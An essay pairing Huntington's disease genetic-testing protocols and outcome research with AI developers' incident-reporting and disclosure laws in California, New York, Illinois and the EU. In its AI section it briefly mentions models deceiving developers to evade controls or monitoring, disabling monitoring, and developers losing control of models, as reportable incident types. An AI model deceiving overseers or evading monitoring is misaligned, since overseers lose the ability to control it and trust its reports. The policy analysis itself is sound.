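In 2007 a man known in court as XX killed his wife. He was convicted of manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility and detained in a psychiatric hospital, where his doctors began to suspect Huntington's disease. They made a provisional diagnosis shortly before one of his daughters, known as ABC, became pregnant in July 2009. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, the doctors asked XX whether they could tell both daughters, and he refused. Wellcome Connecting Science's *The duty of care* (2020) reports that he refused because he feared ABC might end the pregnancy.

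The doctors respected his wishes. ABC had the baby, and learned in 2013 that she had inherited the disease. She sued, arguing that she would have made different reproductive choices if somebody had told her of the risk.

The protocols did not settle the matter, because they are written for predictive tests and XX's doctors were diagnosing a man who was already ill. The 1994 committee had excluded diagnostic tests, though it noted that such tests could profoundly affect relatives.

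Medical Brief, a news digest, reports that when the High Court first heard ABC's claim in 2015, a different judge worried that a duty to tell relatives would undermine confidentiality and public trust in doctors. In 2020, Yip ruled that the doctors had a legal duty to balance ABC's interest in knowing against her father's and the public's interest in confidentiality, and then to act on the outcome. They had to tell her only if her interest outweighed the others.

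The duty is narrow, and doctors do not have to track down distant cousins. PHG Foundation's *After ABC v St George's* (2020) explains that it applies only where professionals have a close relationship with the person at risk, and that it is more limited than the guidance doctors already had to follow.

ABC lost because the judge, Yip, found that the doctors had balanced the interests and reached a decision open to them. It was difficult for ABC to argue otherwise because, as University Hospital Southampton's *ABC a duty to balance conflicting interests* reports, her own expert evidence included a concession that reasonable clinicians who weighed the interests properly could have decided not to tell her. ABC had also once made the same choice about her own sister, and Yip thought it would be "unduly harsh" to hold the hospital liable for it. Nor was the court persuaded that telling ABC would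 have changed what happened.

The judgment establishes only that reasonable doctors could disagree about whether to stay silent. The British public is divided too. Wellcome Connecting Science describes a survey of almost 2,500 people in which 40% said that professionals should share genetic information with relatives even without the patient's agreement, and 37% said only with it. This looks closer to an even split than to the strong support for sharing that the charity describes.

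XX knew his diagnosis and wanted to keep it from others, which is a claim to confidentiality, so the case should not be read as a victory for the right not to know. ABC never had the chance to choose ignorance, because she did not know there was a choice, and doctors could hardly have offered it to her without giving away the secret. Protecting one person's confidentiality can therefore take away another person's choice about whether to know.

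### Can a clinic know a result and hide it?

Some at-risk people want to avoid passing on the disease but don't want to learn whether they have the gene. Clinics can help them in several ways, which differ mainly in how much information somebody has to hide.

The simplest is exclusion testing, which avoids producing the unwanted result. Suppose the at-risk parent is again the man whose mother had Huntington's disease. He inherited one copy of the relevant stretch of chromosome 4 from her and one from his healthy father. When his partner is pregnant, the laboratory uses DNA markers near the gene to see which copy he passed on, without testing the gene itself.

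Before the test, the fetus has a 25% risk. The risk falls to almost zero if the fetus has the healthy grandfather's copy of the gene, and rises to 50% if it has the affected grandmother's copy, because nobody has checked whether that copy is the altered one. The father's own risk stays at 50% either way, and the clinic learns nothing about his gene that it would have to keep from him.

Couples who choose exclusion testing generally intend to end any pregnancy at 50% risk, and if the man does not have the gene, every pregnancy they end for this reason would have been unaffected. If a couple changed their minds and continued the pregnancy, the child would have the same copy from the grandmother as the father. If he later fell ill, the child would then know that he or she had the gene too. The protocols warn couples not to have a prenatal test if they would continue the pregnancy regardless.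 Even so, support for exclusion testing has grown a little. The 1994 text said that centres "may still perform" it, while the 2012 text says that it should be available.

A couple can instead ask the laboratory to test the fetus for the gene directly. MacLeod and colleagues say that clinics should consider this when the couple request it during a pregnancy, but warn that the at-risk parent's own status stays unknown only if the result is normal. A positive result shows that both the fetus and the parent carry the gene. If the father is at 50% risk, the chance of this is one in four, so the couple have to prepare for both pieces of bad news at once.

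Non-disclosure embryo testing tries to remove that risk by never telling the couple whether the laboratory found any affected embryos. The couple have IVF, the laboratory tests the embryos directly for the altered gene, and the clinic transfers only unaffected ones. They can have a child without the disease, and the at-risk partner can remain ignorant of his own status, provided that the clinic gives no hint of the results.

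Keeping a man's result from him while testing his embryos is much harder than staying silent. If the embryos show that he almost certainly does not have the gene, the couple no longer need the testing, but telling them so would reveal his result. The doctors therefore have to go on offering IVF cycles to people who do not need them for this purpose. If a cycle produces no embryo to transfer, they may also have to perform a sham transfer, pretending to place one in the womb, because cancelling might lead the couple to guess that all the embryos were affected.

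MacLeod and colleagues said clinics should discourage non-disclosure testing. They thought keeping the person from learning their status would be extremely difficult in practice, and they were troubled by doctors performing sham transfers when the risk of an affected child was practically zero. They preferred exclusion testing of embryos, which also respects the wish not to know but doesn't require the clinic to pretend.

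Withholding results is easier in research, although researchers may hold the same kind of result that a non-disclosure clinic struggles to hide. When an at-risk person deposits DNA for research instead of taking the test, researchers can genotype the sample (count its repeats) without telling the donor the result. The unit that collects the DNA must promise in writing to use it only for the stated purposes, except that the family may be given access after the donor dies.

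Researchers can usually keep this promise because nothing that happens to the donor depends on her result. They do not have to offer her a different treatment or explain why they have stopped one, and the people she meets at the study need not know the result. Keeping the promise will be harder to defend if a treatment that delays the disease becomes available. Research teams that made the promise when no such treatment existed could then be holding results that would lead some of their donors to seek it.

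## Did the protocols prevent harm, and at what cost?

The protocols assume that a Huntington's result can harm the person who hears it. When clinics began testing, doctors saw a bad emotional reaction as the greatest risk and worried especially about suicide, according to Timman's 2005 Leiden doctoral thesis, *Huntington's disease: Psychological aspects of predictive testing*. Clinics have since tested thousands of people, and suicides after a result have been rare. It is much harder to show that counselling and waiting kept them rare. That matters to an AI developer thinking of copying these steps, because they take a lot of time and skilled staff.

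### Suicides and other emergencies

Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, sent questionnaires to testing centres around the world. They asked about "catastrophic events" after a result, defined as suicide, attempted suicide or admission to a psychiatric hospital. Of 4,527 people tested, 44 (0.97%) had such an event.

| Event | People | Of whom had symptoms of Huntington's |
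|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 5 | 5 |
| Suicide attempt | 21 | 11 |
| Psychiatric admission | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 44 | 24 |

More than half of the 44 had symptoms, including all five who died. Huntington's disease can itself cause depression and impulsive behaviour, so some of these events might have happened without any test. But the result seems to have mattered too, because 11 of the 13 people without symptoms who had an event in the first year after testing had received bad news.

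Almqvist and colleagues found two risk factors, unemployment and a psychiatric history in the five years before the test. People whose linkage test had only raised or lowered their estimated risk had proportionally as many events as people who got a definite answer from the direct test. With only 44 events to analyse, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two groups.

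The general suicide rate in Huntington's disease provides a baseline for these numbers. Van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study*, used records on 20,912 people in Enroll-HD, an international study that collects data from participants every year. Among carriers (people with the altered gene, whether or not they are ill) there were 72 suicides per 100,000 person-years, compared with 8 among other participants. The second figure is based on a single death, so the ratio between the two is very rough.

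Of the 29 carriers who died by suicide, 27 were already ill, and their median age was 55. For someone who took a predictive test at 30, the risk of suicide may therefore be highest long after the clinic's planned follow-up has ended. Asking about suicidal thoughts in advance would also have missed many of these people, because only 29% of those with an answer on record had reported such thoughts.

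Suicide and hospital admission are also a narrow measure of harm. Almqvist, Brinkman and colleagues followed people for five years after the test and reported in 2003 that 21.8% had an adverse event. This doesn't contradict the 0.97%, because they counted a wider range of serious problems. Mocanu and colleagues point out that people in such studies had received their results in person, as the protocols require. Delivering results this way evidently does not prevent every bad reaction.

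### What the early follow-up missed

The first reviews of the psychological research were reassuring. According to Timman's thesis, they reported that no study had found increased distress in carriers or non-carriers at any point in the year after testing, and that people's state of mind before the test was a better predictor of how they coped than the result was. A 1997 commentary in *The Lancet* was titled "Few psychological consequences of presymptomatic testing for Huntington disease".

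Timman, Roos and colleagues (2004), in *Adverse effects of predictive testing for Huntington disease underestimated*, thought this conclusion was premature. They had questionnaires from 181 at-risk people who took the linkage test in Leiden, and from many of their partners. The questionnaires measured hopelessness (on a scale from 0 to 20), unwanted thoughts about the disease, efforts to avoid the subject, and general well-being. Participants filled them in before the test, a week after the result, and at intervals for up to ten years.

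Carriers' hopelessness rose in the week after the result, then fell to its lowest point after about 18 months. It then rose again, and after seven to ten years it was higher than before the test. A study that ended at the low point would have recorded a good recovery. Non-carriers became much more hopeful at first, then moved back towards their starting level. Results on the other measures were better. Carriers' unwanted thoughts had declined by the end, so the late rise was in pessimism about the future, not in every kind of distress.

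Early symptoms could explain some of the carriers' pessimism, but their partners, who were not at risk, followed the same pattern. Timman and colleagues think several causes are likely, including the result itself, the approaching age of onset, and illness and death among relatives. The carriers were about 45 by the last round, and the average age of onset in the Netherlands was 47. The study had no comparison group of untested at-risk people, who might also have become more pessimistic at 45, so it is unclear how much of the late rise came from knowing the result.

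Thirty-nine of the study's 181 participants never came back after receiving their result. Among the non-carriers, those who left had been about as distressed before the test as those who stayed. Among the carriers, those who left had been considerably more distressed, with average scores of 7.6 compared with 5.2 for hopelessness and 17.9 compared with 12.0 for unwanted thoughts. So the researchers lost track of distressed people mainly when the news was bad, and those were the people they most needed to hear from. By the last round, only 56 of the 181 remained.

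Some carriers left the study because doctors had diagnosed them with Huntington's. Partners and relatives later told the researchers that several of these carriers, who had coped well until then, reacted to the diagnosis with severe depression and suicidal behaviour.

This problem also affects the worldwide count, because a testing centre can report only the events it hears about and can easily miss a carrier who avoids everyone connected with the test. The figure of 0.97% is therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much. Leiden's problem was not unusual. Timman, Stijnen and Tibben reviewed 40 follow-up studies of predictive tests for Huntington's and other late-onset diseases, and found that nine gave no dropout rate and 18 did not describe the dropouts.

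Later studies are consistent with modest average harm and worse outcomes for carriers than for non-carriers. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* covers 98 people tested for Huntington's or one of two similar brain disorders. Distress was low throughout, but by the second follow-up carriers were more distressed than non-carriers, mostly because the non-carriers had improved. In *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*, Quaid, Eberly and colleagues (2016) found that 56% of people with a repeat count below 37 were less depressed after testing than before, while depression generally stayed the same or got worse for 64% of those with a higher count.

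Timman's thesis reports that a substantial minority of non-carriers had trouble adjusting to the good news, which surprised researchers who had concentrated on carriers. Someone who has always expected to fall ill may have avoided marriage, children or a long training, and learning at 40 that this was unnecessary is not simply a relief. They may also have a sibling who tested positive. Such cases are a good reason for the rule that clinics contact everyone within a week, whatever the result.

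Questionnaires about distress can also miss what people gain. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026) describes a synthesis of eight studies based on people's own accounts. Before the test, participants described fear, uncertainty and grief for what might be coming, but many felt afterwards that they had regained some control over their lives.

### Did counselling make the difference?

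We would expect low rates of harm if the protocols worked, but also if most people can eventually absorb this kind of news, or if the people who ask for the test are unusually resilient.

The studies can't separate these explanations, because almost everyone in them had counselling. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins et al., 1992) describes the first Canadian programme, in which all 135 participants had counselling before and after the test. The researchers could therefore compare people by test result but not by how much support they received. The participants had also chosen to be tested. Timman cites some evidence that applicants are more resourceful and emotionally robust than other at-risk people, and warns against extending the findings to everyone at risk. A clinic that gave the same results to people who had not sought them might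 see much more harm, even with excellent counselling.

A randomised trial could show whether the protocols prevent harm, but few clinics would be willing to withhold support from half the patients who test positive for Huntington's. A trial could instead compare a fuller protocol with a lighter one. The closest to this is a small study at the University of Alabama, *Factors Influencing Completion of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease (HD)* (Patel and Sung, 2017), which examined the effects of simplifying the clinic's procedure. In January 2014 the clinic cut the number of visits from five to three, moved genetic counselling to the telephone and replaced the psychiatric interview with a postal questionnaire.

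The clinic had hoped that more people would complete testing under the new procedure, but 49% did, compared with 54% under the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result deserves little weight because only 46 people began testing in the whole period, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with a group of that size split in two. Patel and Sung measured completion but not distress, so their study cannot show whether the two omitted visits had been protecting anyone.

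The case for pre-test counselling therefore depends mostly on clinical experience and on what happens in consultations. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of the latter in *Counseling patients in the predictive genetics clinic for Huntington's disease*, for which they observed 20 consultations with 15 patients in England and Wales. One patient, Jonathan, had a 25% risk. His grandfather's symptoms had appeared after a minor stroke, which Jonathan thought might have triggered the disease. His mother also seemed well, so Huntington's felt rather remote to him.

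None of this would have come up with a blood test alone. Counselling can correct a misunderstanding before the result arrives, which is a benefit whether or not it also prevents suicides. Anyone borrowing from the protocols can rely on this claim more safely than on a claim about lives saved.

### Why most people never took the test

In surveys before the test existed, between 40% and 79% of at-risk people said they intended to take it. By the end of 1991, about 5% of those at risk in six countries had done so. In later figures from Timman's thesis, the share who asked for testing when a registry or clinic approached them was 9% in Wales, 10% in Indiana, 16% in the Manchester area and 20% in the Vancouver area. In the Netherlands, 24% of the at-risk people on the national register had taken the test by 1997. In the United States, the share is about 10% to 15% and has hardly changed since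 1993, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019). These figures are based on different ways of counting who is at risk, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries, but all are far below what the surveys suggested.

The protocols' repeated appointments and compulsory wait do not seem to be the main reason people decline testing. The best evidence comes from PHAROS, a study that ran from 1999 to 2008 and enrolled 1,001 at-risk adults who had chosen not to learn their status. Researchers analysed the reasons given by 733 of them. The most common reasons, each cited by 66%, were that there was no effective treatment or cure and that they would be unable to undo the knowledge. About 60% said they were not concerned about the length or burden of the testing process.

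The Italian study *1993–2014* supports the same conclusion. Its 120 applicants' most common reason against testing was the difficulty of accepting a positive result. Only two mentioned the complexity of the protocol, and both had withdrawn. The Italian and PHAROS samples probably leave out people who can't face hospitals at all, since the Italians had already come to a clinic and the PHAROS participants had agreed to join a long research study. Still, most people who avoid testing do not seem to do so because of the procedure.

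Concern for family can also affect the decision to test. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* quotes a young adult who was putting off the test partly for the sake of their father and siblings, and who thought a positive result "would crush them, maybe even more than it would crush me".

Low uptake is therefore mostly a matter of choice. Protecting that choice was one of the protocols' main purposes, so it would be a mistake to count every untested person as a failure. The choice also isn't always final. Quaid and colleagues found that 104 of the 1,001 people in PHAROS changed their minds and took the test elsewhere during the study. The fact that people can take the test later but can't unlearn the result is a good reason to give them time, even without evidence that a wait reduces distress.

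Waiting for a treatment has brought less benefit so far. More than half of the PHAROS participants expected a treatment within ten years that would postpone the disease, but none arrived in that time.

The low uptake reveals a gap in the protocols, which tie nearly all their support to the test. Georgetown University Medical Center reports that clinicians have fewer conversations with people who decline, who may also need help living with a 50% risk. Karen Anderson, who led the analysis of people's reasons for declining, is particularly concerned about clinical trials that accept only people who know their gene status. Someone who has avoided the test for years may take it to get into a trial, even though testing is still not in her interest.

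### Delay, distance and paternalism

Between 1987 and 1997, 1,032 at-risk people in the Netherlands applied for the test and 752 went ahead, so more than a quarter stopped before being tested. Some presumably thought it over and decided they would rather not know, a choice the counselling and the wait are meant to allow. Others may have found the process too slow or the clinic too far away. The totals don't separate these two groups.

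Benjamin, Adam and colleagues (1994) reported that living far from a genetics centre had limited people's access to the test in the early years, and they developed ways of providing it in patients' own communities. Having several appointments adds to the travel. The UK process now involves at least four: a preliminary session, at least one counselling session before the test, one appointment for the blood sample and one for the result, with a month between the counselling and the blood sample.

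The objection to the protocols is that they're paternalistic. An adult who has watched her father die of Huntington's disease and has thought about the test for ten years may reasonably feel that she doesn't need to wait another month. The information is about her own body, and she will have to live with it whatever the counsellor thinks of her reasons for wanting it.

Counsellors say their role is to help people decide, not to judge them. Doheny and colleagues saw them mix neutral questions with gentle challenges, such as asking how a patient would cope with a positive result. But patients know that the clinic controls the test. In an earlier study that Doheny and colleagues discuss, Sarangi and co-workers argued that patients work out which reasons the clinic considers good and are likely to "engineer their responses" to match.

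If that happens often, it is a practical problem as well as an ethical one. A recent psychiatric history was one of the two risk factors in the worldwide count. A patient who thinks she will be refused the test if she admits to depression has a strong reason to hide it, and if she does, the clinic can't arrange the extra support that the assessment was supposed to show she needed.

Timman's thesis gives the standard reply, that psychological evaluation "should not be viewed as an obstacle to be jumped". Its purpose is to find people who will need more support afterwards. The 1994 rules are consistent with this, since an applicant may refuse the evaluation and still have the test. The reply is weaker where clinicians can stop the test on their own judgement, as the 2016 American protocol allows, because the evaluation can then be an obstacle.

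Some patients do seem to use the process as its designers intended. Four of the 15 people Doheny and colleagues followed had previously gone to a clinic, decided against the test, and later returned. The month's wait is also easy to defend while there is no treatment, because the delay rarely harms anyone's health. But none of these studies compared a month with a week, so the exact length is a convention.

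After the direct test replaced linkage testing in 1993, Dutch clinics had to decide whether to tell patients whose linkage results had a 1% to 9% chance of error that a better test existed. Some people objected that this would infringe the patients' right not to know and stir up old distress. The clinics told them and invited them to discuss a second test. About 30% took it, and nobody's result was reversed. The clinics could not have known that beforehand, and staying silent would have left patients unable to resolve a doubt that mattered a great deal to some of them.

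### Results without a counsellor

Mocanu and colleagues objected to Denmark's automatic release of results because it conflicts with the protocols and because of evidence about online health records generally. That evidence is mixed. Patients who can see their records are better informed, but automatic release can increase anxiety, and some patients would rather wait longer than read serious news online. Very little of this research concerns genetic results.

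For Huntington's disease, Mocanu and colleagues reason from the harm that clinics have already seen. If some people react badly to a result given in person, more may do so when they read it alone. An intermediate or reduced-penetrance result would be easy to misread without help. People with good news might skip the follow-up appointment and miss support that some of them need. These are sensible predictions, but nobody appears to have measured what happens when Huntington's results arrive automatically.

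MAGENTA, a randomised trial in cancer genetics, tested people for variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and gave them their results online. Distress in the groups that had no counselling was not significantly different from distress in those that did. This is the best evidence against the assumption that counselling is always necessary, but it doesn't transfer well to Huntington's. Very few people in the trial tested positive, so most received good news. A woman who carries one of these variants can also have regular screening or preventive surgery, while a Huntington's carrier has no comparable option.

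Digital records also make confidentiality harder to protect. Some Huntington's centres leave the reason for referral out of the record, use a pseudonym, or keep the result on paper, so that this information doesn't reach an employer with the rest of the patient's file. But staff may then mix up patients or be unable to find a result when someone needs it.

Mocanu and colleagues do not object to giving results by video, as clinics in England and Wales sometimes do. A counsellor can still check that the patient wants to hear the result, explain it and notice how she reacts, and the patient doesn't have to travel. It is also still unclear whether giving results remotely is as safe as giving them in person.

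## What must AI developers disclose, to whom and how soon?

A Huntington's clinic owes a test result to the person tested and may tell others only with her consent. AI developers have no patient to protect, and lawmakers have begun to specify whom developers must tell. So far, lawmakers have concentrated on harm that has already happened. Test results that warn of future harm usually reach the authorities later and in less detail, and developers sometimes don't have to report them at all.

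Three American states have passed laws of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the act's main article with text that closely follows California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

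All three laws apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the publishing duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The European Union's equivalent is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Following the Code is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a company may show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. A company that signs the Code accepts its reporting rules.

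### What counts as an incident

The state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
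- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The laws count the risk only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

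In the first three kinds of incident, the harm has already happened. Deception is closer to a warning, since a deceptive model may not have hurt anyone yet. But deception does not count as an incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

There is a reasonable case for this exception. Testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour, and if companies had to report every success to the state, the most careful ones would file the most reports and might decide to test less. The exception is also narrower than it looks because, on a plain reading, it does not cover a model that disables its monitoring during ordinary work for the company's staff or during a coding test not designed to detect deception. Still, developers don't have to report results from the tests most likely to catch a deceptive model. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk has "materially increased".

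California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This deadline applies only once an incident has occurred, so an evaluation that reveals an imminent danger does not trigger it by itself.

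The EU rules also depend on harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain listed harms, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance for other kinds of AI system. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the two shortest reporting deadlines as two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers have up to 15 days to report other incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

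European reports must be much fuller, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the company's response. An American state gets the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does a bad test result count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, except some deception outside a test designed to elicit it |
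| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | As in California |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Only if it is already an incident |
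| All three states | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | The state agency, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes, if it concerns internal use |
| All three states | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The public | By the time of release | Yes, large developers summarise results |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly audit of a large developer | The public, the agency and the attorney general | 30 days after the company receives the report | Only indirectly |
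| EU Code | Putting a model on the market | The Commission's AI Office | Beforehand | Yes |
| EU Code | Serious incident | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No |

### When a test goes badly and nobody is hurt

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer finds that an unreleased model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Nobody has used the model for this, so the finding is not an incident under any of the three states' laws, and no report is due within 72 hours. What the company must disclose later depends on its plans for the model.

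To release the model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time the model comes out. It can do this in a system card. If the company first spends five months adding safeguards, the public may hear nothing during that time. That may be sensible, since the model is not yet available to the public, but it means the timing of disclosure depends on the release date rather than on how serious the results are.

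If the company instead kept the model for its own staff, it would have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". Whether the February finding belongs there is debatable, because most of the danger comes from outsiders who might obtain the model. A finding that the model evades the company's own monitoring would belong there much more clearly. The quarterly summaries are therefore more likely to include bad alignment results than bad capability results.

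If the company shelves the model, it does not have to tell outsiders what it found. The finding could still be useful to a government, because other developers may be only months away from building a model with the same ability.

A developer that has signed the EU Code must also send the AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market. BCLP says the report covers the systemic risks the developer has identified, its analysis of them and its precautions. The February result would therefore reach a regulator before the public could use the model, even though nobody had been hurt. Of these rules, this one most clearly requires a developer to tell a government about a bad result, but it too applies only if the developer launches the model.

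Signatories must also track and document relevant information. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that they must do so because the signs that lead up to an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time anyone realises they matter. An alarming test result could well be one of those signs. The developer would then have it on file if something later went wrong, although the AI Office might see it only then.

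A company with no duty to report may still break the law by being too reassuring. All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements that were reasonable and in good faith. After the February test, the company could stay silent for a while, but it would risk breaking the law if it announced that the model posed no biological danger.

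An AI developer's employees can also report things that the company doesn't have to. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee monthly updates and share what she reported with officers and directors every quarter. A laboratory technician in a Huntington's clinic who told an outsider about a result would be breaking one of the strictest rules in the protocols, but a tester at an AI developer may have legal protection for doing something similar, because strangers could be hurt if she keeps quiet.

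### What the public gets to see

Much of what the state agencies receive will stay confidential. The laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and California has a confidential portal for both, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Legislature explained in the law that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if it became public. The documents may therefore be information hazards. State officials may share incident reports with others, including the federal government. The public will get yearly overviews without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

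This is a form of staged disclosure, in which different parties are told at different times and in different detail. The Huntington's protocols allow very little of it. A clinic withholds a result from a patient's brother to protect the patient, and it does not plan to give him a shorter version later. An AI agency that withholds a report from the public is supposed to be protecting the public, so it has a reason to release whatever is safe to share.

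Developers can also redact the documents they must publish, but only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing the information, and keep the full text for five years. The trade-secret ground is the worrying one, because it protects the company rather than the public, and the company is the first to decide what qualifies.

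Illinois will add an outside check in 2028. Auditors will check whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and publication, but they will not have to test any model, so Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* slightly overstates the requirement when it describes "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". Auditors will get unredacted versions of what the company has published and any other material they reasonably need. They might well notice if the February result was missing from a release summary, and their report must describe any material departure from the rules.

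The Illinois General Assembly took some care to keep the auditor independent of the developer. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer publishes the report, with "appropriate redactions", and sends the same redacted version to the agency and the attorney general.

### What developers have promised

Safety frameworks used to be voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. These sums are modest for such companies, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue a developer needs to count as "large". Smaller companies that have trained a big enough model must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties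 for failing to report.

The exact wording of the frameworks now matters more. Each state law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The list does not include telling a government about an alarming result that is not an incident, so a developer can decide whether to promise that.

Frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion even on subjects that the laws do list, such as outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes several examples, including Anthropic's policy, which provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for independent third-party evaluation "when available and feasible". If a company decides outside testing is not appropriate or feasible, its own staff may be the only people who know about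 a bad result.

When scoring the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues assessed transparency as part of risk governance, along with matters such as decision-making, audit and board oversight. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a company that matched the industry's best existing practice on each point would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest in any of the four areas they assessed. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can borrow from older industries.

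Their findings also suggest that bad news could get lost inside a company. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. It was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. A tester with an alarming result would presumably tell her manager, but many of the frameworks don't make clear who must be told next.

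Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Such changes should now be easier to spot, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the law may also encourage vague commitments, because a company that promises to notify a government within a week can be fined for taking two weeks, while one that promises to "consider" it is fairly safe. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording.

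### Letting evaluators inside

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose embedded assessments, which go further than the laws or the frameworks do. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more. Evaluators with this much access will probably learn things that the company would rather keep quiet, so the two sides need to agree beforehand who will be told.

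Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure. The developer and evaluators could publish nothing, or only a statement that the review took place. The statement could be worse than nothing, because readers are likely to assume that the review went well. A summary report gives the main findings, but readers have to trust whoever chose them. A detailed report lets readers see the evidence, the limits of the review and the recommendations the company has not acted on.

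There are also four levels of escalation, which determine who hears a serious concern directly. At the first level there is no formal procedure, so evaluators can only raise the concern with the people they happen to be working with. At the other three, the agreement can direct the concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board of directors, or a government body. The two scales are separate, so a developer could publish every detail and still have no procedure for an urgent warning.

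Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to government if the other mechanisms had failed.

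This order makes sense for a gap in a monitoring system that the company can fix in a month. It is less suitable for an urgent danger, since it may take weeks to establish that a board will not act.

### Who controls the report?

Under the proposal, the developer would see the report before publication and could redact sensitive information on narrowly defined grounds. The evaluators would keep editorial control and would say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

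The case for this is that developers have both good and bad reasons to cut material. A precise description of a weakness in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it, so the company may well need to remove that description. But a company free to cut anything could also remove a finding because it was embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. If the evaluators state whether each cut affects their conclusions, readers can worry less about those that don't and know that something important is missing when one does. Under the state laws, by contrast, the company both makes the cuts and describes them.

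All of this is voluntary, however, so strict terms might put developers off. Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may fear legal or reputational trouble if evaluators uncover improprieties, and may also fear that people working on site will come across trade secrets. A company might refuse any assessment rather than accept a detailed quarterly report that it cannot edit. Nobody independent would then be looking for problems, and outsiders would learn nothing.

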